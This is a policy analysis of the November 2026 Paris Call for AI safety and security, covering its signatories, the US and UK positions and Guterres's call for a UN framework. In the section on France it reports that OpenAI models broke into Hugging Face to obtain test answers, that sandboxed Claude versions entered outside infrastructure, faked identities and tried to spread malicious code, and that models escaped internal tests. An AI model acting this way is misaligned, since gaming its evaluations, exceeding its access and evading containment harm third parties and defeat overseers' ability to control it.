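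The Call sets no dates, so its signatories don't risk the embarrassment of missing a deadline, as governments did with the one they set themselves in Seoul. Still, outsiders will be able to see whether a public repository of test methods appears and whether governments open their channels for whistleblowers. On those points the Call is easier to check than any statement governments endorsed at the summits since Seoul.

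### Six governments or nine

The official lists of signatories differ. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) names six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society organisations. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the same six governments and ten companies on the evening of 10 November. The Dutch government's page, published that morning, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and leaves out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer.

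The Canadian page describes the Call as open to new endorsements, so three more governments may have joined overnight. But on 11 November Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, had called for better regulation of AI but had not signed. The nine governments on the Dutch list are also the same nine whose leaders took part in the meeting, according to the Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026).

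Dutch officials may have published an earlier list of expected signatories. A list of participants is less likely, because three companies on the Dutch page (Cohere, Domyn and Synthesia) are not among the seven that the French presidency recorded as present. More than one version of the text circulated. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, the signatories want urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian copy lacks the last two words.

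Lists of the signatories conflict, and the safest count is six governments and ten companies. Britain certainly took part, but it is unclear whether it signed. If it did, that would be some evidence that it no longer follows Washington's lead on such texts, but the lists are too inconsistent to support that argument.

Five of the six governments had already signed the Call for Control, so France was the only new signatory. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part but did not sign. China did not sign either and is not on the French list of participants, so it may not have been invited. Google and Meta are not on the list either. They have since accepted outside auditors under the White House Accord, which suggests that opposition to all outside scrutiny was not why they stayed away.

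The companies that did sign include OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models caused the summer's incidents. Neither company is based in any of the six governments' countries. The three governments in the EU can regulate what the companies sell there, but the other three have much less leverage and would otherwise depend on the companies' goodwill.

### The same host, 21 months later

Macron had also hosted the summit that produced the Paris statement of February 2025. In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the statement's first priority was access to AI to reduce digital divides, and the only risk it mentioned was to information. The Paris Call brings back subjects that governments had dropped in 2025, including weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. It no longer covers jobs, gender or the environmental impact of AI.

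The number of governments signing fell from 58 to six, partly because Macron invited only eight other leaders. Governments outside the meeting may have had no chance to refuse. But the earlier text at least showed that a wide range of countries would sign something together. The Paris Call lacks that kind of legitimacy because it has only six governments behind it, all fairly rich.

A few organisations, among them Hugging Face, had endorsed the statement in 2025, but it contained no separate obligations for them. In 2026 the developers signed alongside presidents and prime ministers and accepted a list of duties. Including them helps when only the developer can do what the text requires, such as building a shutdown mechanism. It also makes a strict text harder to agree on, since a company can refuse to sign a clause that would stop it from releasing a product.

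The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although the text has almost none of the language about inclusion and the environment that Washington reportedly disliked in 2025, and mentions the UN only in a list of earlier meetings. The United States had endorsed the New Delhi declaration once India removed such language. One likely reason for the difference is that the Paris Call asks for oversight of developers and the Indian text did not. However, the two texts also differ in other ways, and Washington may have had reasons unrelated to the wording.

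### How France explains its change

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, attributes the new concern to the accidents of summer 2026. In *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), he explains why France took the subject to the UN Security Council that September. Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American company, to get the answers to the exercise they had been set. In a second series of accidents, several versions of Anthropic's Claude that were supposed to have no internet access entered a company's infrastructure without permission and tried to distribute malicious code by creating false identities.

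Barrot stresses that both developers had already promised to make their models more secure. He thinks it would be naive to assume governments know about every incident, and describes the Council meeting as the start of a slow but irreversible effort at international regulation.

The accidents are a convincing reason for urgency, but they cannot be the whole explanation. The Élysée's communiqué presents the November meeting as a continuation of talks between national leaders and the heads of AI laboratories at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, three weeks before the first accident. France was therefore already dealing with the laboratories at the highest level, and the accidents gave it specific cases to cite, including one with a partly French victim.

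France's conduct at home is mixed. On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI. These meetings usually deal with subjects such as nuclear weapons and intelligence. But Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, points out that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

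France has also kept its economic ambitions for AI. On 2 December the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) announced a public-private venture for "sovereign" AI research. France wants both safer frontier models and a larger European share in developing them. The Paris Call leaves room for both aims, since it opens with AI's contribution to economic and scientific progress, calls for "predictable" regulation and defends open models. France would face a harder choice over a rule that delayed the French developer Mistral as well as OpenAI.

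### Britain's new prime minister and the Manchester Compact

The Paris Call partly meets Britain's two objections to the 2025 statement. It addresses national security fairly well, since it covers cyber-attacks, weapons and loss of control. It is less clear about global governance, because the signatories have not yet decided whether they need a mechanism for cooperating on incidents.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister after the refusal, has explained the new policy without discussing the old one. In his speech to the UN General Assembly in September, he said that everyone had heard the warnings about AI and that governments had to take them seriously, according to B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). He added that he knew how worried people were, and promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted a common set of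 global principles and standards on transparency, access and safe development. Koopman (2026), in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency*, reports him as saying that governments, not technology companies, should take the biggest decisions about AI.

This is a clear change of tone from Britain's emphasis on growth in New Delhi. Burnham presents it as a response to public concern and recent warnings. He also sees a diplomatic role for Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November he joined Macron's meeting and thanked Macron for advancing international cooperation, according to *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

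Burnham set out his own proposal, the Manchester Compact, on 30 November. It would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, for incident reporting and for independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The Paris Call has similar themes, but the G20 is much harder to persuade, since it includes the United States, China, Russia and India and normally works by consensus.

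Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes four principles of oversight that must accommodate American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies, as well as internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) says Britain has an opportunity to lead on preventing loss of control of AI, provided it wins the support of the United States and China.

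The British government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers gave a similar reason for delay in July 2025. Common rules would spare British companies from having to obey stricter rules than their rivals. But Britain could legislate alone, and waiting lets the governments least interested in an agreement delay a British law. It also deprives Burnham of the best evidence he could offer other governments that Britain is sincere.

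### The dispute over whether the Call has teeth

CeSIA, the French non-profit that helped lead the Global Call for AI Red Lines, said the Paris Call lacks a means of enforcement, Stanciuc reported. Its wording supports this, since it provides for no body to check whether signatories keep their promises and no consequences for those that do not.

Others who want strict rules signed the Call anyway. One of the four civil society signatories, AI Safety Connect, had joined CeSIA in September in asking governments to limit recursive self-improvement. Another is LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's research organisation, although Bengio had asked the Security Council for licences that would go much further. The other two are SaferAI, which works on AI risk management, and the French think tank Ifri. Their signatures suggest that they considered the Call a useful step, but don't show that they thought it sufficient.

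Macron defended the Call by citing "real risks to our collective security" and commitments from everyone present on better evaluation, shared alerts and responsible developers. He described the evaluations as independent and public, but the companies agreed only to support independent evaluators where appropriate and to publish what is not sensitive.

A better defence is that the Call deals with problems that had just occurred. Governments had learned of models escaping during internal tests, and seven weeks after the Security Council met, OpenAI and Anthropic promised ways to shut models down during training and internal use. A future government could turn the shutdown clause into law fairly easily by adding a test of whether the mechanism works, a condition that triggers it and a penalty. The clause on outside evaluation would need rewriting, because its exceptions could cover almost any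 refusal.

### Guterres asks for a global framework by late 2027

On 23 November Guterres asked governments to draw up, within a year, a framework that would include every country and deal with the dangers of AI. He warned that people could lose control of the technology without international oversight, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Xinhua reported that he told the Security Council the next day that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, the safeguards needed against those risks, and independent oversight of the whole arrangement.

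The deadline was the main new element, since Guterres had already asked for common baselines in July and for a framework with independent oversight in September. He also wanted companies to be accountable the way makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants are. Taken literally, that would be a demanding limit, because regulators can keep an unsafe drug off the market and ground an aircraft after a crash. But he did not propose giving anyone such powers over AI models, or say whether the framework should be binding.

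The Secretary-General named few prohibitions, apart from his long-standing demands for human control over nuclear weapons and a treaty on autonomous weapons. The UN's human rights office was more specific in 2021, when it recommended banning AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026, *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*). In the same speech, the Secretary-General also discussed disinformation, the energy and water that data centres use, and competition for minerals. A framework that covered all of these would attract more countries but take much longer to agree.

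One year is very short by the UN's standards. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, then took eleven months to settle the terms of these two bodies, neither of which can make rules. Governments will at least have opportunities to make progress in 2027, including the second Global Dialogue, the Geneva summit, the review of the Global Digital Compact and Britain's G20 presidency. They could have a short declaration on common ways to test models ready by November 2027, but almost certainly not an oversight body with access to American and Chinese laboratories.

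No government appears to have publicly committed to the deadline by early December. EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) had reported in October that the White House still opposed global governance of AI. China supports a larger role for the UN but has not offered to open its developers to independent oversight. The signatories of the Paris Call and the Call for Control are the most likely supporters, though neither group has set itself a deadline.

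Guterres will not be in office to hold them to it. He steps down at the end of December after ten years, about five weeks after making the request and nearly eleven months before the deadline. A departing Secretary-General can ask for things the US government dislikes without worrying about losing its support, but governments know they can wait for him to leave.

Guterres's successor will inherit the request but can drop it, along with its one-year deadline, without anyone's permission. The new Secretary-General may have reason to do so, since the United States, Russia or any other permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for the job. The Panel and the Dialogue will continue because the General Assembly created them. Hickok and colleagues expect the next Secretary-General to have to build on the Panel's first report and on the projects that Guterres announced in Geneva,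 which include the child safety pledge and a global fund for AI.
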